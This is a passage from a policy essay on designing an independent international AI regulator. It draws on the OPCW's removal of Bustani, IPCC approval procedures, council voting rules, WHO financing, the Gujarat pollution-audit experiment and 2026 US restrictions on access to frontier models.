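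The United States tested that promise within eight years. In 1952 the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, dismissed American employees who had refused to answer a Senate committee's questions about communism. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans working for the UN. The UN's administrative tribunal later ruled in favour of eleven of the dismissed employees, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly had to honour the compensation awards. By then, the dismissals had already shown other staff that they could lose their jobs too.

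An AI regulator would need to apply the UN Charter's ban on staff taking outside instructions to companies as well as governments. The Charter's phrase "any other authority" already covers companies, but an AI regulator, unlike most international organisations, would probably hire most of its experts from the few firms it oversees. An engineer who hopes to return to a developer in two years may favour that developer without being told to.

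### A director whom states cannot easily remove

The director is the easiest person for a government to pressure, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found in 2002. The OPCW checks that states have destroyed their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. Its founding treaty has its own version of Article 100. Its first director, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, took office in 1997, and in May 2000 the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation for a term ending in May 2005.

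By early 2002 the United States wanted Bustani to leave. John Bolton, then an undersecretary of state, gave him 24 hours to resign, Bustani said in a 2013 interview (*To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser). The American government accused him of poor financial management and of destroying staff morale. Bustani believed the real reason was that he was trying to bring Iraq into the organisation, which would have led inspectors to find no chemical weapons there and weakened the case for war. Bolton denied this and blamed Bustani's incompetence, but several diplomats supported Bustani's account, according to Common Dreams (2013). They also said that the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, had threatened to cut its contribution.

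The outcomes of the votes that followed depended on how abstentions were treated. On 21 March the United States asked the OPCW's executive council to call for Bustani's resignation. The motion needed two-thirds of the council's 41 members, or 28 votes, and failed with 17 for, 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special conference of all member states, where removal needed two-thirds of the states that attended and voted (Brugger, 2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*). On 22 April, 48 states voted for removal, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. Abstentions didn't count, so the motion passed with 87% of the vote, although fewer than half of the 98 states present had supported it.

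The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations* called this the first mid-term dismissal of a UN agency's head, though the OPCW is formally independent of the UN. Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears staff disputes for many international bodies.

The OPCW argued that the ILO Administrative Tribunal had no power to hear Bustani's case because, as director, he was not a member of staff and the decision to remove him was political. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003). It held that ending an appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the reasons are political. It reasoned that a fixed term protects a director's independence, and that this protection would be worthless if member states could end the term whenever they liked. Grave misconduct might exceptionally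 justify removal, but only after the director had been able to defend himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had no such hearing, so the tribunal set the decision aside.

Bustani got his lost salary, 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had already chosen his successor, the Argentinian Rogelio Pfirter, in July 2002 (Gordon, 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*). The judgment vindicated Bustani but came too late to protect the organisation's independence when he was removed. The OPCW also had to pay the damages itself, which would hardly deter another powerful member from forcing out a future head.

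An AI regulator's treaty could close most of these gaps. It should list the grounds for dismissal and keep the director in office until an independent panel has ruled on whether they are met. A vote to dismiss should need two-thirds of all members, so that a government can't avoid a difficult choice by abstaining. The director's contract should also name the tribunal that hears disputes, as UNESCO's has since 1999.

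A single long term for the director would be safer than two short ones, because governments can punish a director by refusing reappointment. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom the other 14 members of the Security Council supported. However, a treaty cannot easily stop a large contributor from threatening to withhold its money, as the World Anti-Doping Agency has found.

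### Keeping the facts apart from the decisions

If the people who test models also decide what happens to them, governments and companies will try to influence the test results. Many proposals therefore separate the two jobs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) only partly separates scientists' work from governments' decisions. Scientists write its long assessment reports, but governments approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, and any government can hold up a sentence. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the full report.

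This procedure makes it hard for governments to disown the summary later, since they have agreed to every line. It also lets them remove what embarrasses them. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, governments cut about three-quarters of the summary's section on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead work on the underlying chapter. He wrote that they could agree only on text that made none of them uncomfortable. They left the full chapter intact, but far fewer people read it than read the summary.

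Governments have less control over what the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes, because they do not approve its yearly summary line by line. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. Their summary may inform policy but may not recommend specific policies, and the panel does not cover military uses of AI.

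Even so, the panel couldn't avoid a political dispute. In February 2026 the Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel can work without American consent because it depends on published research, but inspectors would need that consent to test unreleased American models.

A regulator's findings would also be under more pressure than those of either panel. A finding that a model is dangerous could delay a release worth billions of dollars, whereas a climate summary doesn't immediately close a particular company's factory. The regulator's testers should therefore write and sign their findings, and the director should send them to the governing council unchanged. The council could reject the recommended response if it published its reasons, but it could not edit the results.

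This would not remove all influence over the facts. Whoever chooses the tests can avoid looking for an inconvenient danger, and outsiders cannot fully check tests that must stay secret. A second team, chosen separately, could repeat a sample of those tests.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

The council could also agree on which results will trigger which responses before anyone knows whose model will fail. This is probably the best protection against favouritism in individual cases, though it works only if the council follows its own rules.

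The European Union's budget rules show how states can avoid the penalty for crossing a published threshold. Members agreed in the 1990s to keep their deficits below 3% of national income, with fines for euro countries that persistently broke the limit. By 2003 France and Germany had both done so. The European Commission recommended the next step towards a penalty, but in November the members' finance ministers suspended the procedure. The EU's Court of Justice annulled part of their decision in 2004, and the following year members loosened the rules.

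In 2011 the EU changed its rules so that a fine proposed by the Commission takes effect unless a large majority of states votes against it. Yet when Spain and Portugal broke the EU's deficit limit, the Commission itself recommended fines of zero in 2016. Automatic penalties made it harder for finance ministers to protect one another, but moved the political pressure to the Commission.

Governments can also put pressure on a body's measurements. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them. In 2021, WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to investigate, found that staff had altered data under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes kept China at 78th place in the 2018 edition instead of 85th. At the time, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, one of those leaders, disputed the findings. The Bank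 ended the ranking.

The treaty should set the procedure for changing a threshold but not its value. Testers might propose a revision, the council would vote, and the new threshold would apply only to models submitted after the vote. Nobody could change a threshold to make a model already being tested pass or fail.

The voluntary system that the United States created by executive order in June 2026 is less open. It lets the US government see powerful new models before anyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the threshold for including a model is classified. Secrecy may stop adversaries from learning which abilities worry the government, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats similar models the same way.

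### Seats and votes

A governing council has to balance the interests of the few states that host all the frontier developers against those of other states. There is little to regulate without the host states' cooperation, but an accident could harm almost any state.

Suppose the council has 30 seats, of which 6 go to states that host frontier developers and 24 to states elected by region. If all 30 vote, three possible rules give these results:

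| Rule | Votes needed | Can the 24 decide without the 6? | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 16 of 30 | Yes | Any 15 states |
| Two-thirds | 20 of 30 | Yes | Any 11 states |
| Majority of each group | 4 of 6 host states and 13 of the other 24 | No | 3 host states, or 12 of the others |

Raising the voting requirement from a simple majority to two-thirds protects the host states less than it may seem. All 6 voting together would still need 5 allies to block a decision. They would probably either refuse to join a body that could order their companies to stop work even if all 6 objected, or join and ignore it.

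Requiring a majority of each group solves that problem without giving any single state a veto, but any 3 of the 6 host states can block any decision, even one that the other 27 states want. The United States could usually block a decision if it had two close allies among the 6, and China would also need two partners.

Both parts of this design have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology and fills the rest by regional election. The fund that helps developing countries follow the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a committee of seven developed and seven developing countries. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority within each group. This system has worked for more than thirty years, but the fund mostly distributes money, which is easier to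 agree about than restrictions on a strategic technology.

The council can use different voting rules for different decisions. It makes sense to require a majority of each group for setting the acceptable level of risk and the budget, since neither will work without the host states' consent. A simple majority could approve updates to the tests, because the tests would otherwise fall behind the models. The director should be able to issue an urgent warning about a particular model without a vote.

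All of these rules should set voting thresholds as a share of the full membership. If only votes cast counted and 12 of the 30 states abstained, 12 of the other 18 would be enough for a two-thirds majority.

The most awkward question is which countries count as host states. If only the United States and China had frontier developers, a group of six would need a looser definition, and every government that narrowly missed qualifying would dispute it. The council should review the list of host states on a fixed schedule, using published figures such as the computing power used to train the largest models in each country.

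### Votes by computing power, or equal shares

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposes a body under the G20 in *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*. Its members would be the G20 states, any other state where a company above a computing threshold has its headquarters, and those companies themselves, which would have full votes.

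Under the plan, states together hold twice as many votes as the companies. Each state's share depends on how many qualifying companies it hosts, with a minimum of one vote.

Suppose 20 companies qualify, of which 10 are American, 6 are Chinese and one is in each of four other countries. Ten other member states host none. If each company has one vote, the states have 40 between them. The ten states without a company get one vote each. The six host states share the other 30 in proportion to the number of companies they host, at 1.5 votes per company, so the United States gets 15, China gets 9 and the other four get 1.5 each.

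The American government and its companies would then control 25 of the 60 votes, and China and its companies 15, for a combined total of exactly two-thirds. The ten states without developers would have one-sixth of the votes between them, too few to block a decision that the other members supported under either a simple-majority or a two-thirds rule.

This arrangement would probably appeal to Washington, and Beijing might find it acceptable, but it would not make the body independent of the most powerful states. It would also reward a country for having many companies above the threshold, whether or not they are safe, and a government could gain votes just because a large developer split in two. SCSP would balance the companies with non-voting advisory committees of academics and civil society.

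FAIRR would only have issued non-binding rules for national regulators to adopt, so being outvoted would have mattered less. Most states would find it much harder to accept being outvoted in a regulator with binding powers.

Bayer takes almost the opposite approach and gives equal representation to states, industry, researchers and civil society. She thinks no group should dominate, so states would keep a veto over the founding standards but not over how the staff enforce them. She also proposes rotating seats, open nominations, a right of appeal and public comment on important decisions.

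If each of the four groups had a quarter of the votes, states could not pass anything alone, and the other three groups could outvote every government. This arrangement seems unlikely to survive the first serious dispute, particularly as states would have to enforce the result. The groups are not independent either. Many AI researchers work for developers or depend on them for funding and computing power, so industry could end up controlling more than a quarter of the votes. Somebody would also have to decide which organisations represent civil society, and governments could set up friendly ones.

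Bayer's split between standards and enforcement is more useful than the equal shares. States answer to their citizens, so they should decide what level of risk to accept, but they have a much weaker claim to decide whether a particular company has stayed within it. Researchers and civil society could have seats on the panel that hears appeals, and companies could explain technical problems to the council without voting on rules that bind them.

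### Does independence on paper make a difference?

Under the World Bank's founding agreement, the Bank's officers may not let a member's political character influence them, and "only economic considerations" may count in their decisions.

In *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland tested whether the Bank follows this rule. They looked at the ten elected members of the UN Security Council, who serve for two years and then must step down. Joining the Council makes a country's vote more valuable to large powers, above all the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, but it doesn't suddenly increase the country's need for a dam or a school.

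A study of 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 found that countries received more World Bank projects while they sat on the UN Security Council. The result held after accounting for economic and political conditions and for lasting differences between countries. The size of the loans did not change.

The study shows a pattern but does not show that a bargain caused it. Governments on the Council may have better access to officials in New York and Washington, or apply for more projects. Favouritism may also not always do much damage. In 2013 Dreher and Vreeland, with Stephan Klasen and Eric Werker, found that evaluators rated Council members' projects worse only when the country had a lot of short-term debt. Still, a ban on political considerations clearly didn't make the Bank indifferent to who sat on the Security Council.

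In the 30-seat council, the same thing could happen to the 24 states elected by region. A powerful government could offer them loans, chips or access to models in return for their votes, without instructing the regulator's staff. Secret ballots would make such deals harder to enforce, because the buyer could not check how a state had voted, but citizens could not check either. Secret ballots may suit the election of a director, but votes on rules should be public.

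In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Ranjit Lall examined whether more independent international organisations perform better. He compared organisations' performance ratings, many of them from donor governments' official reviews, and looked closely at three UN food and farming bodies. He measured formal independence, which an organisation's rules grant, separately from independence in practice. Organisations with more independence in practice performed better, but formal independence did not predict performance.

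Lall's explanation is that states can usually get around rules when they care enough. An organisation resists states better when it has strong partners outside national governments, such as charities and companies, and when its work is too technical for governments to control closely.

Frontier AI is technical, but an AI regulator's obvious partners are the developers, and alliances that protect it from governments could leave it serving those companies. Universities, insurers and independent testing groups would be safer but weaker partners. Donors' ratings may also reflect what donor governments like, and comparing organisations at one time can't fully show whether independence improves performance or organisations gain independence because they perform well.

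Formal rules are still useful despite these findings. Bustani would have been in a stronger position if the Chemical Weapons Convention had set out how a director could be removed. But the findings suggest that the designers should assume a large state will try to get around each rule, and should make any attempt slow and visible.

### The host state can still cut off access

Rules about staff and votes matter little if the country where the developers operate can stop the body from seeing their models. In 2026 the US government showed twice how easily it could do this.

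The first occasion was the order against Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

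The government used export-control law, which it had never before applied to access to an AI model in this way, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The government lifted the restrictions around the end of the month, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

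An international inspector would have been a foreign person under that order, regardless of how the council voted. Moving the body's headquarters to Geneva would not have helped, because the order applied wherever the person was.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran into the second restriction. It has no legal right to see American models and relies on voluntary agreements with their developers. The institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. The institute had, however, been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

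Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An official told Politico that the White House wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That concern is reasonable for models that can find unknown flaws in software. But the same official said that the developers were "American companies", a reason that would justify excluding any foreign tester for as long as the US government wanted.

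On 12 October Britain announced that its testers would again see leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* attributes the renewed access to lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and contacts made at a summit with King Charles. Narayan cautioned that anyone who relies on another country's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", a remark also reported in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

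Britain, a close American ally with the best-funded government testing institute, still needed several weeks of diplomacy. Most members of an international body would have less influence. Bayer wants the European Union to launch the organisation because other states trust it more than the United States or China. That trust might help to recruit members, but it would not give their inspectors access to a model in California. China's government could shut out foreign testers just as easily.

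A treaty could require each host state to pass a law exempting named inspectors from its export controls before it takes its seat. The host could keep a right to delay a test for security reasons, perhaps for up to 14 days, if it gave those reasons to a small panel with security clearance. Without a fixed limit, a delay could easily last until after the model's release.

A government may break even a binding promise. The United States has a treaty duty to let people invited by the UN travel to its headquarters in New York, but in 1988 it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. An AI regulator couldn't get around a refusal by moving, because the models it needed to test would remain in the country it left. It could at least announce that it had not been allowed to test a model, and other governments could then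 decide whether to let that model into their markets.

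## Who should pay for the body, and who should work in it?

A government or company can influence an organisation in which it has no vote if the staff know their jobs depend on its money. It can threaten to stop paying, as the United States has done with its dues to the World Anti-Doping Agency. It can also pay only for the work it likes. If a donor to an AI regulator funded only tests of whether models could help someone make biological weapons, the staff would run more of those tests and fewer of the others, whatever the member states had voted for.

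### Dues, gifts, fees and endowments

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had both problems. Its members owe compulsory dues, called assessed contributions, which the UN calculates mainly from the size of each country's economy, according to WHO's *Assessed contributions*. Governments, foundations and others also make voluntary contributions. WHO can spend some of this money as it chooses, but most is earmarked for a theme or a particular project.

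The table shows how much each source contributed to WHO's base budget for 2024–25, using the shares in WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025). It also includes two sources that the base budget doesn't use.

| Source | Share of base budget | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed dues | 19% | A member state, which may eventually lose its vote |
| Gifts without conditions | 9% | The donor |
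| Gifts for a theme or project | 58% | The donor, who also decides what the money is for |
| Charges on gifts, to cover administration | 14% | Donors, indirectly, by giving less |
| Fees on companies | None | The company if the fee is voluntary, or the legislature if it is compulsory |
| Endowment | None | Nobody, once the donor has paid |

WHO's accounts show that donors' restrictions can leave some needs underfunded even when the total budget is nearly covered. In March 2025 it had received or expected 96% of the money for its base budget but was still $317 million short for salaries, because donors had tied most of the money to other things. Its work on health coverage had 102% of its approved budget, while its work on health emergencies had 60%.

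Dues, which members are legally obliged to pay, proved no safer than voluntary gifts when the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave WHO. WHO stopped counting on American dues and lowered the total dues it expected for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million, a loss of $261 million. The United States also ended agreements for voluntary gifts of which $259 million was still unspent, so WHO lost almost the same amount from each source.

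WHO's members have since tried to reduce its dependence on donors. In May 2025 they raised dues by 20% for the second time running, and they want dues to cover half of the core budget by 2030–31, up from 16% in 2020–21 (WHO (2025)). For 2026–27, WHO could count on a little over $1 billion in dues, about a quarter of its $4.2 billion budget, according to Devex's *WHO grapples with deepening funding shortfall*.

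WHO receives only about 70% of its members' dues, and nine members have lost their votes for not paying, according to Health Policy Watch's *Operational Risks Amidst WHO Cuts*. The United States owed three-quarters of the unpaid dues for 2025, but 46 other members also failed to pay on time, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*. Voluntary contributions still made up 83% of WHO's revenue in 2025, and the organization's workforce shrank by nearly 10%.

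If an AI regulator copied the UN's scale for dues, the United States would pay 22% and China about 20%. The regulator would then depend on the two states with most of the frontier developers for about 42% of its dues. The treaty could cap any state's share at 10%. On a budget of $100 million, the other members would have to pay about $22 million more between them, which they could afford if there were enough of them.

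WHO also collects a small amount in company fees, outside its base budget. Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests that use its network of flu laboratories together pay an annual contribution set at half the network's running costs. AI developers could pay for shared testing in a similar way. Any large developer could threaten to leave if the fee were voluntary, but would have to persuade a legislature to repeal a compulsory one.

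An endowment is the only source of funding that nobody can cut off later. Japan provided most of the original endowment for the United Nations University, a research body that receives nothing from the UN's regular budget. But a regulator that spent 4% of its endowment each year would need $2.5 billion to produce $100 million, and the income would not rise just because testing had become more expensive. The regulator could also ignore complaints, since it would not need anyone's money. A reserve worth two years' spending would be a better aim, because it would give the regulator time to replace a contributor without making it unaccountable.

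### When the inspected company pays the inspector

Credit ratings are the usual example of the risk in letting companies pay for their own assessment. A company or bank that issues a bond generally pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. An issuer could take its business elsewhere if it disliked a rating, so an agency had a reason to rate generously.

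The agencies' models of house prices were also poor, so that history doesn't prove that the fees caused the errors. More direct evidence comes from Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

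In 2010 the US Senate voted for a public board that would assign credit rating agencies to some issuers, but Congress replaced the plan with a requirement to study the idea. The best test of such a reform therefore comes from pollution control in India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor. An audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, which was usually less than it would have cost to take and analyse the required samples, and some auditors were evidently not taking them.

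Duflo and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
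3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but when the colleges measured the same factories, they found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

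The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the factories where the central pool paid them, so better firms joining the new system can't be the only reason for the improvement.

The factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off water or electricity, for factories far above the limit. It had cut off one or the other at about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment.

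The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at factories under the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which is weaker evidence that the bonus helped on its own.

### What carries over to AI audits

An AI auditor that hopes a developer will hire it again has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. The White House accord doesn't remove that reason, because it lets each company choose its auditor. The Cato Institute defends this choice because it avoids government licensing, which could be slow and prescriptive. But a central pool doesn't need government licensing. An industry body could keep a list of qualified auditors, collect the fees and assign auditors at random, and each developer would still get an independent expert.

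There would be far fewer audits of frontier models, however. If six developers each released four models a year and every model were audited, there would be 24 audits, and repeating 20% of them would mean about five repeats. If five organisations shared the work, each would have roughly one audit repeated per year, which is far too few to base its pay on. The body should repeat a much larger share, at least until it knows which auditors are reliable. When it draws an auditor for a developer, it should also exclude any that sell that developer other services, which could leave very few to choose from.

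AI auditors also agree less about what to measure. In Gujarat, the regulator had listed the pollutants and set legal limits, and two teams with the same equipment should have got similar readings. Two teams testing an AI model may use different methods and find different weaknesses. If the body paid auditors for agreeing with a second team, they might stick to standard tests and miss a new danger. It would be better to pay them a bonus for finding serious problems that another team could reproduce.

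Finally, the factories changed their behaviour in response to honest reports because a regulator was ready to punish them. Honest AI audits would probably do less if the reports went only to the company's board, as they do under the accord.

### Separate money for separate jobs

In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published a plan for dividing the work and its funding. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, were responding to the idea of an AI counterpart to FINRA. They doubted that a majority of public members on the board would be enough, because those members can acquire conflicts of interest of their own over time. They therefore wanted to separate three jobs from the start:

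| Job | Who should do it | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Defining "safe" and "tested" | A standards-setting function separate from the other two | Only neutral sources outside the industry |
| Building shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks | AI companies |
| Evaluating models | Research institutes and non-profit groups, working with other independent evaluators | Not specified |

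One proposal for evaluations was to pair RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. The proposal also included protected funding for assessing effects on privacy and other rights, which companies and security agencies have less reason to pay for.

The plan doesn't specify where the neutral money would come from. Governments are an obvious source, but they bring the risks already described. Philanthropy isn't always neutral either. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest private donors to AI safety research, both invested early in Anthropic. The plan is also unclear about who pays the evaluators, and the evidence from Gujarat is most useful on this question. Companies could fund evaluations with little risk if their money went through a central pool and they had no say in who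 received it.

Nguyen and colleagues would tie this money to access. Developers currently give evaluators access to models at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Under the proposal, each company would sign a single agreement covering several years of funding and access, including access to models it uses only internally. The contract could require a company to keep paying if it stopped giving access, but it could not stop a government from forbidding access, so the host state would also have to promise to allow it.

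The proposal would divide the results into three tiers. The public would see an overall rating, the developer would receive the confidential findings, and only people with security clearance would see details of the most dangerous capabilities. A small cleared group could tell test designers about real threats, but the government would not write the tests. The proposal calls for settling these tiers before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits. Settling them early seems right, and it matters more for an international body, since a host state could otherwise classify every result that embarrassed one of its companies.

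The plan would certify a developer's safety process and continuous monitoring rather than a single model at one point in time. It would describe the first ratings as provisional.

Some critics would give companies less influence than this. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, criticised self-regulation in a September 2026 piece for the Roosevelt Institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants mandatory standards, ultimately set by a government authority. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' deep expertise should inform the rules, but argues that those who gain from weak oversight should not write them. It adds that developers have weakened some of their own safety commitments over the past year.

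The companies' best argument for a larger role in regulation is that few people elsewhere understand these systems as well. Walker (2026), of Google, argues in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* that an industry-backed body under federal oversight could keep people safe without slowing progress. A regulator should draw on the companies' expertise by consulting them and hiring people who have worked for them, but it can do so without letting them control the standards or choose their examiners.

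### Hiring from the companies and keeping the staff

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can recruit such people. It has attracted former staff of OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Early access to unreleased models probably helps, since few other jobs outside the companies offer it.

Pay will still be a problem, because developers can offer experienced researchers several times a government salary. International organisations can narrow the gap a little, because their salaries are usually free of national income tax. Nguyen and colleagues want to stop the job from becoming a stepping stone to work at a developer. They suggest stable careers in evaluation, and scholarships in return for a period of service, which US intelligence agencies already offer.

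Some international bodies limit how long their staff can stay. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons generally sets a limit of seven years, partly to bring in fresh expertise and share posts among countries. An AI regulator should not impose such a limit on its testers, because many of those forced out would look for their next job at the companies they had been testing.

Companies could also lend engineers to the body. Nguyen and colleagues would have these engineers help build the shared tools, which is a sensible limit on their role. An engineer on loan from OpenAI should not test OpenAI's models, and letting the same engineer test Anthropic's would be little better, since it would expose Anthropic's secrets to a competitor.

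Borrowing staff from governments causes a different problem. In the 1990s rich countries lent the UN well over a hundred military officers for its peacekeeping department and kept paying their salaries. Developing countries objected that they could not afford to do the same and were losing influence, and the General Assembly voted to phase out the practice. An AI regulator could avoid this dispute by paying borrowed staff itself and limiting how many came from any one country or company.

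Waiting periods apply to staff who move the other way, from the regulator to a company. In the United States, a senior bank examiner generally has to wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. A year would also suit AI testers. Many of the secret tests they know about would go out of date in that time, but a much longer wait would discourage people from taking the job, because only a handful of companies do this work. The regulator should pay leavers during the wait, because otherwise only people with savings could afford to accept the rule.

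Recruits from developers may also own shares in those companies. An ordinary regulator would tell new staff to sell, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell and may be worth more than many years of salary. If the body refused everyone who held such shares, it would lose some of the best candidates. It could let recruits place the shares with an independent trustee, with a deadline for selling, and bar them from any work on that company or its close competitors. The bar is more important than the trustee, because testers still know what shares they own and so still have a conflict of interest.

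#### Security clearance and nationality

Under Article 101 of the UN Charter, competence and integrity come first in hiring staff, followed by recruitment from as many countries as possible. That order suits an AI regulator, since frontier expertise is concentrated in a few places. If 30 member states shared 150 posts equally, each would have five, and some could not fill them with qualified testers. But if the body hired on technical ability alone, most of its testers might be American or British, and other members would have reason to doubt its neutrality.

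Nationality limits would do more good in senior posts and within each testing team than across the whole staff. For example, every team could include people from at least three countries, and its leader could come from outside the developer's home country.

Security clearance makes this harder. Governments mostly clear their own citizens and share secrets with a few allies, so a Brazilian or Chinese tester would be unlikely to see the classified details of an American model. The council might then have to rely on a largely American team for the most important findings about American companies. No hiring rule fully solves this, but the cleared team could include testers from one or two allied states, and it could tell the council whether a classified finding had affected a model's rating without describing the finding.

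### A rough budget and a levy to pay for it

Britain's AI Security Institute gives an idea of the cost. The government provided £100 million to start its predecessor in 2023, and the institute later reported annual funding of about £66 million, or roughly $90 million. Besides testing models, it advises ministers, does its own research and has awarded more than £15 million in grants. An international body with a narrow mandate could do less research but would spend more on secure premises, translation and repeat tests.

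A budget of $100 million a year is therefore a reasonable starting point. It might divide up as follows, with assumed unit costs:

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 150 people at $300,000 each, including pensions and overheads | $45 million |
| Computing | Running tests on about 24 models | $20 million |
| Outside evaluators | 24 audits and 12 repeats at $500,000 each | $18 million |
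| Premises, security, travel and translation | Two secure sites | $12 million |
| Paid waiting periods | 15 leavers at $200,000 each | $3 million |
| Contribution to the reserve | | $2 million |

The computing figure is the least certain, because tests of agents that work for days could cost several times as much. At this rate, the reserve would take far too long to build up unless the founders also made a large initial payment.

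Suppose the developers covered by the rules together sell $100 billion of AI products and services a year, which is probably a low estimate for late 2026. A levy of 0.1% of those sales would pay for the whole body. If testing cost three times as much, the levy would be 0.3%, so the cost is unlikely to be the companies' strongest objection.

Revenue is an awkward basis for the levy, though. Google earns money from AI through search advertising and cloud services as well as subscriptions, so it would have some freedom to decide which sales to count. A developer that gives its models away might pay almost nothing for a model that needs expensive testing. The levy could combine a fixed charge for each model above the testing threshold with a share of revenue beyond the first $1 billion, so that smaller developers would pay only the fixed charge.

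One or two companies would still provide much of the money. A developer with 45% of sales would pay about 45% of the levy. National laws should therefore make payment compulsory and due a year in advance, and a company's payment should give it no votes and no choice of auditor.

As the Council on Foreign Relations plan recommends, the levy should not pay for writing the standards. If that work took $15 million of the budget, member states could cover it with dues. The American share under the UN's scale would be $3.3 million, small enough for other members to replace if the United States refused to pay. The levy would be harder to protect because most of it would come from American companies under a law that Congress could repeal.

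## Could it inspect AI development as nuclear and chemical plants are inspected?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have sent inspectors into civilian plants for decades. Under both systems, a state declares what it has, and inspectors look for signs that the declaration is wrong or incomplete. An AI regulator could work the same way, but it would first have to decide what its inspectors should count.

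### How the IAEA checks a declaration

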